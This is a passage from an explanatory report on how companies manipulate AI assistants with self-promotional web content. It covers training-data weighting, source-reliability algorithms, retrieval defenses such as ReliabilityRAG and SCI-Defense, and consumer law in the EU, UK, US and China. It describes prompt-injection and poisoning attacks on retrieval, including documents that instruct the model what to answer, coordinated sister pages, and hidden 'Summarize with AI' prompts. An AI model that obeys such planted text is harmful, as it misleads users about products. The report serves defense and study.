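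Giving lower weight to pages that allow anonymous posting would affect only about 0.8% of pages, by Graf and colleagues' counts. But it would penalize a travel blogger for text that strangers might add, unless the developer could apply the lower weight to the comments alone.

Comparing crawls would flag every active discussion, since new comments are normal, and would miss any comment posted before the crawler's first visit. It might work better for choosing pages to inspect more closely, for instance when the same company's name appears in new comments on hundreds of unrelated sites.

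Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating repetitive comments. But these measures only apply to text posted on other people's websites, so they wouldn't affect what Pellworth publishes on its own site.

### What the publisher's identity leaves out

A single weight for Pellworth's website would treat its boasts, safety warnings and firing temperatures alike, but how far to trust the site depends on the claim. Guan notes that Ashkinaze and colleagues, who tested how models weigh news sites, identify this as a core limitation of giving each source one overall rating.

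To weight only the self-published claims of status, a developer would need to know who controls the page, whom each sentence is about and whether the publisher benefits from it. Whether the publisher benefits isn't always easy to determine. When Marlock writes on its website that Pellworth kilns crack, the claim isn't about Marlock, but it isn't independent either. The museum that announces a partnership with Pellworth is a separate organization, but it may receive money from the deal.

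The formula for weighted loss would work just as well with a weight for each sentence, but the classification takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU hours having an 8-billion-parameter model write a two- or three-word topic for each page, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model took. Smaller classifiers would need less compute but would probably make more mistakes about ownership, which often isn't stated in the text.

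Reputable websites create the opposite problem, because they also publish press releases and paid articles. If a newspaper earns a high weight through its reporting, an advertisement written as an article gets the same weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment shows how a model could make this mistake without fixed weights. When the labels were right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the label than on whether a statement agreed with the other evidence. It absorbed false statements with the mostly reliable label better than true ones with the mostly unreliable label.

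*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a similar pattern for familiar news brands in models that read both images and text. The study presented the same facts either with named sources and public records or with anonymous sources and sensational language. The models still judged the poorly sourced version credible under a trusted brand, and the well-sourced version not credible under a distrusted one. Overall, the brand counted about 1.8 times as much as the content.

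Deduplication can make the publisher harder to identify. Suppose Pellworth's press release appears on its own site and on 200 news sites. If the pipeline keeps only the latest copy, as Olmo 3's does, that copy could have a newspaper's address. A developer who assigned weights after deduplication would then treat Pellworth's announcement as journalism. Recording every address before removing the copies would help, since 201 identical texts on one day are a good sign of a press release.

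### The cost to small organizations

Giving little weight to what companies publish about themselves barely affects what a model learns about a widely covered company, but the model could learn almost nothing about Pellworth. The loss could also be sudden. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model's knowledge of a set of facts can change abruptly with their share of the training data, and that the frequency needed to learn a fact depends on the model's size.

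Suppose a model needs the equivalent of ten full-weight pages to learn what a company makes. If Pellworth has 20 pages of its own and no outside coverage, weighting self-published pages at one quarter leaves it with the equivalent of five, which is too few. A famous rival with 400 pages of its own and 300 independent ones still has the equivalent of 400. Applying the same weight to both companies would keep the model from learning what Pellworth makes but not what its rival makes, adding to the advantage that known brands already have.

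Weights based on links would have a similar effect. *Hubs or Fringes* found that websites on the edges of the web's link network more often contain specialized information, including niche advice. A model has the fewest other sources on these specialized subjects.

A developer could limit the damage by reducing the weight of claims such as "Europe's leading maker" and leaving product facts at full weight. The model could then learn that Pellworth makes studio kilns without learning to call it the best. This depends on the sentence-level classification described above. A company could also respond by presenting its praise as fact, replacing adjectives with invented test results.

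### What developers have disclosed

There appears to be no public evidence that any frontier developer weights training text by publisher to counter self-promotion. Leading companies publish few details about how they select and mix their data, so some may do this without disclosing it.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the closest public example, a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun. StepFun placed a readable label before each training document, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the label and the text. After that, it was trained to predict only the text, with the label as context. StepFun used source labels at a far larger scale than the academic experiments did.

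StepFun also runs its own crawler, which processes about a billion pages a day. A classifier based on Wettig and colleagues' WebOrganizer filters out pages written mainly for search engines and keeps the crawler from spending too much time on online stores. Six other classifiers sort web text into quality tiers, and StepFun samples the higher tiers more often and discards the lowest two.

These steps probably remove some self-promotion, but their stated purpose is to make training efficient and the corpus diverse. The filters are based on a page's type and quality, not on whether its publisher is praising itself. The report does not test whether the labels changed which sources the model treats as reliable.

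## Weighing sources when a model searches

A search system can also give publishers different weights when a user asks a question, so its operator can correct a weight the same day instead of waiting for the next model. Web search companies faced the problem of self-promotional pages long before chatbots existed, and they learned to rely less on how a page describes itself and more on which other sites link to it.

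### Trust from links

PageRank, the link-based score described earlier, was Google's first ranking algorithm. In its standard form,

score of p = 0.85 × Σ (score of q / number of links on q) + 0.15 / N

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, and N is the total number of pages. Pellworth can call itself Europe's leading maker as often as it likes without changing its score. But every page, however worthless, starts with 0.15/N and passes 85% of it on. If Pellworth creates 1,000 empty pages that link only to its home page, and nobody else links there, the home page's score rises to 851 times its starting value.

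Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, describe spammers using bogus pages in this way. They sorted 31 million sites into 20 groups by PageRank and checked a sample by hand. Of the sites they could judge, almost 20% in the second-highest group were spam, as were 50% in the ninth and tenth groups.

Their alternative, TrustRank, changes only the last term of the formula. A site now gets a starting share only if a person has checked it, and trust flows from the checked sites along links, shrinking at each step. Pellworth's 1,000 empty pages would have no trust to pass on. The researchers examined 1,250 sites and chose 178, each controlled by an identifiable organization such as a university, government body or company. In the test, the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam.

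The way around TrustRank is to get a link from a trusted site. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards. They also built *honey pots*, which offer something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and contain hidden links to spam. When good sites link to the manuals, the hidden links pass some of that trust on to the spam.

### Trust from accurate facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) proposed judging a site by whether its facts are correct. The researchers, all at Google, used software to extract simple statements from web pages, such as a person's nationality. In its basic form, the method starts by assuming that every source is 80% accurate, uses this to estimate which statements are true, and then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability that its statements are true. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.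 The full version also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that extraction errors don't count against the site.

The accuracy scores differed sharply from PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

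Pellworth could inflate such a score with hundreds of correct but trivial facts. Twelve of the 100 sites lacked enough nontrivial facts to pass the manual check, even though nobody had set out to fool the system. Copying is a harder problem. If many sites copy one site's error, the error looks well supported. Dong and colleagues say that detecting copies across billions of sources needs more work.

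The method also suits claims with one correct value, such as a kiln's maximum temperature, better than a vague claim to be "leading".

### Adding up what sources say

Once a system has an estimate of each source's reliability, it needs a rule for combining sources that disagree. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyze the standard rule for a question with two possible answers. A source that is right with probability p gets the weight

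weight = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because it is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose Pellworth controls three pages that support its claim to lead the market, each with a reliability of 0.6. One independent page with a reliability of 0.75 denies the claim. The result depends on how many sources Pellworth's pages count as.

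| Sister pages counted as | Weight for the claim | Weight against | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources | 1.22 | 1.10 | 53% |
| One source | 0.41 | 1.10 | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, that the system knows each source's reliability, that this reliability is the same whether the claim is true or false, and that the sources err independently. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence a much more restrictive assumption than even starting odds. A system can estimate the actual starting odds from data.

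The sister pages outweigh the independent page only if together they count for more than 2.71 independent pages of the same reliability as theirs (1.10 / 0.405), so even a little shared information should change the answer in favor of the independent page. But if a system ignores dependence, Pellworth can outweigh a better source by adding pages. Eight pages with a reliability of 0.6 would then outweigh one source that is right 95% of the time.

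A simple majority is the best rule if all sources are equally reliable, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows for combining the answers of several language models. It is also the easiest rule for a company with many websites to exploit.

The assumption that reliability doesn't depend on the truth is a poor fit for self-praise. A more general weight for a boast is

weight = log(P(firm makes the boast | it is true) / P(firm makes the boast | it is false))

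If 90% of market leaders and 60% of other firms call themselves leading, the weight is log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41, the same as for each sister page above. If every firm calls itself leading, the weight is log(1) = 0, and the system can ignore the sentence without deciding whether Pellworth is generally honest.

### Estimating reliability by comparing sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system that estimates reliability without human fact-checkers. (*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) Before anyone uses the system, it goes through these steps:

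1. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately.
2. The sources vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
3. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out questions it cannot answer.
4. More reliable sources get more weight, and the vote is repeated until the weights settle.

For each question, the system consults the four most reliable sources with relevant information. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the text it processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

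The researchers also simulated nine sources, some good (right 90% of the time) and some hostile (right 10% of the time). A simple majority vote failed badly once more than four were hostile, while the weighted system held up much better.

In a test with real claims, the system estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers' verdicts. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the actual figure was 73.8%. The politicians' claims had plenty of public information about them, but fewer sources could confirm the account's recent posts. Hwang and colleagues say the method is harder to apply to specialized topics with few references, and studio kilns are one of these topics.

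The method catches a source that is often wrong. But Pellworth's site might be accurate about everything except its own importance, and the method would then give its claims about itself more credibility because the rest of the site is accurate. Coordinated pages are a worse problem. Whenever the three sister pages agree with each other and contradict the independent page, they win the first vote three to one. The system treats this as evidence that the sister pages are reliable and the independent page is not, so it gives the sister pages more weight in the next round.

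### Limiting the influence of a few pages

Other defenses assume that an attacker controls only a few of the retrieved documents and try to keep those few from deciding the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a language model answer the question from each document alone. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model writes the final answer from that group. If two groups are the same size, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked search results.

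The researchers tested this with ten documents, one of which contained instructions telling the model what to answer. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions about the news. RobustRAG is an earlier defense that also answers from each document separately but combines the answers by their keywords.

| Defense | No attack | Attack in the first result | Attack in the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
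| None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The difference was larger for longer answers. When GPT-4o mini wrote biographies and the last document contained the attack, its quality score fell to 9.8 out of 100 without a defense but was 79 with ReliabilityRAG. The researchers report similar trends when the documents contained false statements instead of instructions.

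Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of keeping a malicious document approaches zero as the number of documents grows. They assume that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With a perfect checker, the defense works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents.

Self-promotion can violate these assumptions in several ways. SearchGEO's strongest attacks used three of the ten results, which is more than a fifth. A page that praises Pellworth doesn't necessarily contradict one that recommends Marlock, since both kilns could be good. And in the experiments, the system removed documents that didn't answer the question before it looked for the largest group. If six of ten results never mention Pellworth's market position, and the other four are three sister pages and one independent page, the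 sister pages become the majority once the six are removed.

Two related methods compare documents by meaning, using lists of numbers that represent their text:

- TrustRAG, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes it, groups similar documents to find and remove suspicious clusters. The model then compares what remains with its own knowledge. That knowledge may be of little use for a company it has never encountered.
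- *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves slightly more documents than it needs and forms many smaller sets from them. It looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of these sets, and takes the center as the most trustworthy combination. It assumes a limit on how many of the top results an attacker can alter.

*RAGSentinel* also describes a method closer to provenance weighting. The method gives each document a credibility score and makes parts of the model attend less to text with a low score. This requires no retraining, but somebody still has to supply good scores.

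### Finding pages with the same owner

Counting the sister pages as one source requires evidence that they share an owner. Hwang and colleagues let the operator define a source as anything from a single social media account to a whole news site, so an operator who knew that Pellworth owned all three pages could treat them as one source with one vote.

Technical records and posting accounts can reveal some connections. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the example of a page that links to thousands of differently named sites, all at the same internet address. Researchers traced the Chinese promotion network by looking for accounts that promoted the same companies. Neither kind of evidence proves common ownership, since unrelated shops may use the same hosting company or marketing agency.

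Near-identical wording also suggests copying, and Schuster and colleagues had some success retraining a small model to discount exact repeats. Shared mistakes may be more revealing than shared facts. Two reviewers who give the correct temperature for a kiln may both have read the manual, but if both give the same wrong temperature, one probably copied the other or they had the same source.

A company can avoid these clues by using separate hosts and writing each page from scratch. Asking the model to look for independent sources does not replace ownership data, since the SearchGEO warning did not reduce the success of citation chains against Gemini 3 Flash.

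A system can sometimes show that two pages are connected, but it can rarely rule out a connection, so its designers have to choose a default for uncertain cases. If the system treats these pages as independent, it will accept some artificial consensus, but if it treats them as connected, it will ignore some real agreement among small publishers.

### Scoring text for persuasion

A system can also look for signs of manipulation in the text, without knowing who published it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, have a language model read each product listing or web page and score it from 0 to 1 on five persuasion techniques:

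- Authority, such as stacked certifications and expert endorsements.
- Social proof, such as "everyone is switching".
- Scarcity and urgency.
- Attacks on competitors.
- Reasoning that leads the reader step by step to "choose this".

The overall score depends almost entirely on m, the highest of the five technique scores. When m is at least 0.65, the overall score is at least 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65), and the system flags anything that scores 0.55 or more. A single technique at 0.8 gives 0.59, which is flagged, while one at 0.7 gives 0.53, which normally isn't. Two simpler checks look for garbled text and exaggerated relevance. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so a seller can appeal.

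The main test used 1,152 texts produced with CORE, the method that raised products in a model's rankings by adding arguments or invented reviews. *SCI-Defense* caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had moved an item into the top three, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of unaltered texts. A looser threshold caught 95.8% of the arguments and 97.7% of the reviews, but raised false alarms to 2.5%.

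The table shows how much the detection rate depended on the kind of text.

| Kind of text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| CORE reviews for products | 100% |
| CORE arguments for products | 97.5% |
| CORE reviews for web pages | 77.1% |
| CORE arguments for web pages | 50.0% |
| Added claims of authority | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
| Made-up statistics | 2.7% |
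| Confident tone | 2.1% |
| List of every possible use | 0.8% |

The texts that escaped detection were generally less effective. Rewriting a listing with made-up statistics or a confident tone put it in the top three about 8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the original listings. But listing every possible use for an item improved its rank in 17.5% of cases and was almost never flagged.

Pellworth's status claims could also escape detection. The judge's instructions say to give a low score to a single certification stated plainly, because honest listings contain them. "Winner of the 2025 Golden Hearth Prize" should therefore get a low score whether or not Pellworth won. Yu and colleagues deliberately did not ask the judge whether claims are true. Removing the authority score didn't reduce detection in the main test, and it cut false alarms from 1.2% to 0.5%. Honest sellers apparently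 mention credentials often enough to cause false alarms.

A low false alarm rate can still mean many false accusations. If 1% of a million listings are manipulated and the system catches 93% of them, it would flag about 9,300 manipulated listings and 11,900 legitimate ones, so more than half of the flagged sellers would have done nothing wrong.

GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and served as the judge, so it may have been unusually good at recognizing the attacks. A stronger OpenAI model gave similar results on a smaller sample. The researchers list an affiliation with TopCited.ai, the GEO company that grew out of the same laboratory as CORE, and say the company already uses the defense.

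### Asking the organization that granted the award

The organization that awards the Golden Hearth Prize should know whether Pellworth won it, which an assistant can't tell from the style of a sentence. The assistant could identify that organization, find its official website without relying on a link from Pellworth, and look for Pellworth in the list of winners. It would also have to compare the details, because a museum that bought one kiln from Pellworth has not necessarily made it an "official kiln partner".

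If the museum lists Pellworth, the matter is mostly settled. If it does not, the conclusion depends on how complete the list is. Suppose half of all such partnership claims are true and the museum never lists a false partner. If its list includes a share c of its real partners, then

P(claim is true | not listed) = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

A claimed partnership that is missing from the list has about a 5% chance of being real if the list is 95% complete, but a 33% chance if the list is only half complete. In the second case, the assistant should say that it could not confirm the partnership instead of calling the claim false.

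News publishers already have a system of this kind for memberships. A publisher places a file named trust.txt on its website listing the associations it belongs to, and an association can publish a file listing its members. Software can then check that the two files match. About 3,000 publishers were taking part as of 2024. The files can also list the websites an organization controls, which would help to identify sister pages, although a company that wants to hide its ownership would not list them. Prize-givers and museums could publish similar files.

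None of the retrieval defenses described above treats the grantor differently from other sources. In a weighted vote, if the museum is right about its own partners 99% of the time, its weight is 4.6, and 12 sister pages wrongly counted as independent could outvote it. A system that treated the museum as the authority on this question would check its list first and give the other pages little weight.

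A confirmed award may still mean little. Pellworth could invent the "European Kiln Institute", give itself a prize and publish an accurate list of winners. Some real organizations also sell awards. The assistant would have to judge the organization giving the award too, perhaps by checking whether trusted sites link to it or whether firms with no connection to Pellworth have won.

### Giving newcomers a hearing

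Each of these methods needs some way to treat a source it has no information about. In the TrustRank experiment, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites, about 43%, had no links from other sites and received no trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable because such sites appear low in search results anyway. It would be less acceptable for an assistant if one of those sites belonged to the only kiln maker that suits the user.

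*Topical TrustRank* notes that TrustRank, which scores sites by their links, also favors communities with many pages, and it calculates trust separately for each topic to reduce this bias. Judging sites by the accuracy of their facts helps some obscure publishers, as the 85 trustworthy sites showed. But the software could correctly extract at least five facts from only 5.6 million of 26 million websites, so most sites had too few for a dependable score.

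A short record creates a statistical problem as well. A source that has been right in its only test has an estimated reliability of 100%, and the log-odds formula gives it infinite weight. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record:

| Record | Corrected reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 1 right out of 1 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 18 right out of 20 | 86% | 1.85 |

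A newcomer then starts with no influence and gains some as others confirm what it publishes. This disadvantages an honest firm in a field where nobody checks what firms publish. A system could instead start unknown sources at 0.6, but Pellworth could then create as many as it liked, each with a weight of 0.41.

One compromise is to count all unknown sources that make the same claim as, at most, a single source. The model would still consider the claim, but additional sister pages would add no weight. However, if ten real customers complained about cracked kilns on ten new blogs, their complaints would also count as one. Stricter rules exclude more legitimate information. When Luo and Chen required several pages to mention a brand, they lost most legitimate recommendations.

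The right balance depends on what could go wrong. A user choosing a mug risks little by trying an unknown potter, but a user choosing a kiln for a school needs better evidence that it is safe. The balance also depends on the claim. An assistant could include Pellworth in a list of kilns to consider, attribute the price and dimensions to the company, and leave out "Europe's leading maker" until an outside source supports it. A new firm would still reach buyers this way.

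## Platform rules and law on false claims of status

Consumer law already forbids many false claims of status, and some of these bans predate chatbots. They apply to the company that publishes a claim, so they can stop a false page before a crawler or search agent finds it. But lawmakers had human readers in mind, and it is less clear how the bans apply when only a language model reads the page.

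### Europe's list of banned practices

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires member states to prohibit misleading sales practices aimed at consumers. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Four of the original entries concern status or hidden promotion:

- Displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorization.
- Falsely claiming the approval or endorsement of a public or private body.
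- Paying for promotion in editorial content without making the payment clear.
- Giving the false impression of not acting for business purposes, or posing as a consumer.

A 2019 amendment added fake consumer reviews and hidden advertising in search results, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation.

A regulator does not have to show that a practice on the list would influence buyers. Other false claims are prohibited only if they are likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The table shows how these rules apply to the four lines on Pellworth's website, assuming all four are false.

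| False claim | How the directive treats it | Must it be likely to affect a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified by the Ministry of Crafts" | False approval, always banned | No |
| "Official kiln partner of the National Ceramics Museum" | False endorsement if it implies the museum's approval, otherwise misleading about an affiliation | Only if it is not an endorsement |
| "Winner of the 2025 Golden Hearth Prize" | Misleading about an award | Yes |
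| "Europe's leading maker of studio kilns" | Misleading about status, unless it is mere exaggeration | Yes |

The directive allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally, such as a claim that a kiln is hotter than the sun. "Europe's leading maker" is harder to classify, because some buyers would take it as a statement about sales. Courts and regulators can require Pellworth to prove a factual claim and can treat it as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate, but an assistant that finds the claim online cannot require proof.

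The directive protects only people who buy for purposes outside their work. It protects a hobby potter but not a professional studio, although other laws on misleading advertising may protect the studio. It also covers only practices connected with selling or promoting a product. The BBC reporter's page about eating hot dogs sold nothing, so the directive probably doesn't cover it.

A company can also invent the body that approves it. The EU has addressed this for labels about environmental or social qualities. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)143* (2022) contains a proposed ban on such labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The European Union's consolidated text of September 27, 2026 defines a certification scheme as one in which a third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, monitors compliance. If Pellworth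 set up a "European Kiln Institute" to check its own kilns, the scheme behind its "green kiln" seal would not meet that definition. Only the general rules would apply to a "best kiln" seal, because it isn't about environmental or social qualities.

### British and American rules

The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* contains nearly the same bans on false claims of approval, unauthorized trust marks, undisclosed paid editorials and hidden business purposes. They took effect on April 6, 2025. Business Companion, a guide for British traders, lists 32 practices that the act always treats as unfair, alongside general bans on misleading consumers.

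The act also makes it unlawful to offer traders a service that writes fake consumer reviews or helps others to submit them. Its definition of writing includes creating text by any means, which would cover the output of a language model. Both Pellworth and a GEO vendor that invents a satisfied customer for it would therefore be at risk. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

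The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, addresses disguised self-promotion more directly in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect on October 21, 2024. The section on *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024) forbids a business to "materially misrepresent, expressly or by implication," that a site or organization it controls gives independent opinions about a category that includes its own products.

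In published answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff say that this section covers more than websites. A company would also break it by inventing a seal of approval and putting it on its own goods, as Pellworth might do through its institute. But a company may publish reviews from an affiliated institute if the reviews are objective and independent.

The same section is the only part of the rule that covers endorsements by organizations. If Pellworth invents an endorsement from a museum it doesn't control, the rule does not apply, although the FTC Act's broader ban on deceptive practices still could. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations of the rule, but competitors and customers cannot sue under it. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives recipients five business days to name the person responsible for their policies and describe how they will comply.

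### What search companies forbid

On May 15, 2026, Google changed its spam policies to state that they also apply to AI-generated responses in Google Search. PPC Land (2026) describes this as a clarification that added no new rules. The policy now defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

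Google's spam policy, as it appeared online in late November 2026, has no clause about companies that rank themselves first, though Google reserves the right to act against spam it has not listed. A news report reposted as thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) concludes that the change explicitly bans tactics such as biased "best of" lists, which is a stronger reading than the policy's wording supports.

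Several existing clauses could still apply to Pellworth, depending on how it promotes itself:

- **Many pages:** Google forbids generating large numbers of unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and creating several sites to hide the scale of such content.
- **False information:** The clause on scams covers attracting users by intentionally displaying false information about a business.
- **Someone else's site:** Google may act against a third party's page that appears on a trusted site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. Press release services are exempt, as are advertorials meant for the site's own readers.
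- **Comments:** Promotional spam in forums and blog comments breaks the policy, even if the site's owner doesn't know about it.

The penalty for a page on someone else's site depends on where the user is. Outside the European Economic Area, Google can take manual action against the page. Inside the area, it may instead classify the page as separate from the rest of the site. Google's systems then learn over time to rank the page independently, so it doesn't immediately lose the benefit of the site's reputation. The second approach resembles provenance weighting because it changes how much credit the page receives from its host without removing the page.

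On October 17, 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to developers and said that the service filters out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. Xun Kong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了*, points out that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognize every kind of manipulation. Kong also argues that part of the GEO industry profits from weaknesses in AI judgment and may shrink as models improve.

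### Two fines in China

Chinese regulators have punished companies for false claims intended to influence AI answers. National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的* (2026) describes a case against Beijing Baifu Technology, which sells GEO services. In May 2026, inspectors found six plaques on its office wall with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". The company had bought them for a total of 2,400 yuan, and the organizations named as issuers were not legally registered.

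Baifu had also published articles calling itself a leading GEO company, with a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising, and it had paid intermediaries to spread them so that it would rank higher in AI search. The district regulator fined it 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). Baifu accepted the decision and apologized, but said the matter concerned only its own publicity and had not harmed its clients.

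In October, IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026) reported a later, similar case in Shenzhen. A small GEO provider had tested which kinds of content AI models favored, then invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms to make AI citations more likely. The city's regulator treated this as false publicity and fined the provider 50,000 yuan.

Both regulators relied on China's unfair competition law and its rules for online competition, without needing a special law on AI answers. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), who study competition law at Nankai University, argue that under these laws GEO with truthful information is ordinary competition, even if a company repeats the information often. They also argue that invented rankings can be unlawful without proof that an AI cited them or that a customer believed them.

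Chen and Zhu would require more evidence for the separate accusation that a company disrupted an AI service. According to IT Home, the Beijing regulator considered that Baifu's conduct had interfered with AI search. Chen and Zhu argue that a wrong citation alone doesn't establish interference in the legal sense. Because AI answers vary, they recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the company published and when.

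The fines may not deter many companies. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade continued after television investigators exposed it in March, and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Some vendors had changed their language, and now offered to improve the "accuracy" of models' information about a brand. China also has voluntary standards for the industry, which cover visibility measurements, contracts, prices and manipulation, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026).

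### A "ten best" list with no named author

Suppose Pellworth publishes "The 10 Best Kilns for Beginners", ranks its own kiln first and does not say who wrote the list. AI assistants often cite lists that favor their publisher. Whether Pellworth's list is lawful depends on where it appears and what else it claims.

| Version of the list | Likely result |
|---|---|
| On a site called Independent Kiln Reviews, which Pellworth secretly controls | Unlawful in the US, EU and UK |
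| On the same site, with a notice that Pellworth owns it | Still a violation of the US rule |
| On a site with a neutral name that never mentions independence | Depends on the overall impression |
| On Pellworth's own site, under its logo | Probably lawful if the rest is accurate |
| On any site, with a false certification or an invented customer review | Unlawful |

The second row follows from the FTC staff's answers, which say that a disclosure cannot cure an express claim of independence. If a site only implies independence, a disclosure may be enough, but staff would look at the impression the whole site gives. The unsigned list on the neutral site has no disclosure, so Pellworth would have a weak case if readers took the list for an outsider's verdict. In Europe, Pellworth would also have to make its commercial purpose clear unless the context already did so.

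When Pellworth calls its own kiln "the best" and readers can see that Pellworth is speaking, the claim is mostly boasting. "First of ten kilns in 200 hours of testing" is a factual claim, so Pellworth would need to have done the testing.

### When only a model reads the page

A false claim of certification is probably unlawful even if no person opens the page. The European Union's definition of a commercial practice includes any commercial communication directly connected with promoting a product to consumers, and does not require a consumer to read it. Authorities can also order a company to stop without proving that anyone lost money or that the company meant to deceive.

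It is less certain how the law applies to claims that are judged by their effect on buyers. The directive's test is the effect on the average consumer whom a practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed". If an assistant repeats Pellworth's claim, the consumer receives it indirectly and possibly in different words. Pellworth could argue that the assistant was responsible for those words. A regulator could answer that Pellworth wrote the page so that assistants would repeat it, and a contract with a GEO vendor would be evidence of that intent. Baifu, for example, promised clients in its contracts a place among the top three or top five in AI search results.

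AI assistants could also shift the line between boasting and deception. The law tolerates exaggeration because people recognize it. A buyer who reads "Europe's leading maker" in a company's brochure knows who wrote it and can discount it. If an assistant repeats the claim without attribution, the buyer may take it for an independent finding.

Disclosures have the same problem. Pellworth might state its ownership clearly at the top of its list, but an assistant might recommend the kiln without repeating the disclosure. The US rule concerns how Pellworth presents its website, so Pellworth could comply even if the assistant's user never learns who made the ranking.

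Some text is meant only for machines. The prompts behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found tell an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. This doesn't claim that an outside body approved the company, so the bans on false approval fit it poorly. A regulator might instead argue that the button hides its commercial purpose. Google's rules for web pages are clearer. They forbid text that is placed solely to manipulate search engines and that visitors can't easily see, even if the text is true.

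The company that runs the assistant may have duties too. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, anyone who publishes information derived from consumer reviews must take reasonable steps to keep it from being false or misleading. An assistant's summary of reviews seems to fit that description, though a court might disagree. Writing about Chinese law, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi argue that an AI provider should not be liable for every false page it cites, but cannot escape responsibility just by calling its technology neutral.

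Even a successful case may not correct language models' answers. Chen and Zhu warn that reposts and stored copies can keep a claim in circulation after the company deletes the original, and deleting a page does not change a model already trained on it. European authorities can also make a company publish a corrective statement, which would give crawlers and search agents a page that contradicts the claim. Such a page may be especially useful when the company is small, like Pellworth, and little else about it exists online.
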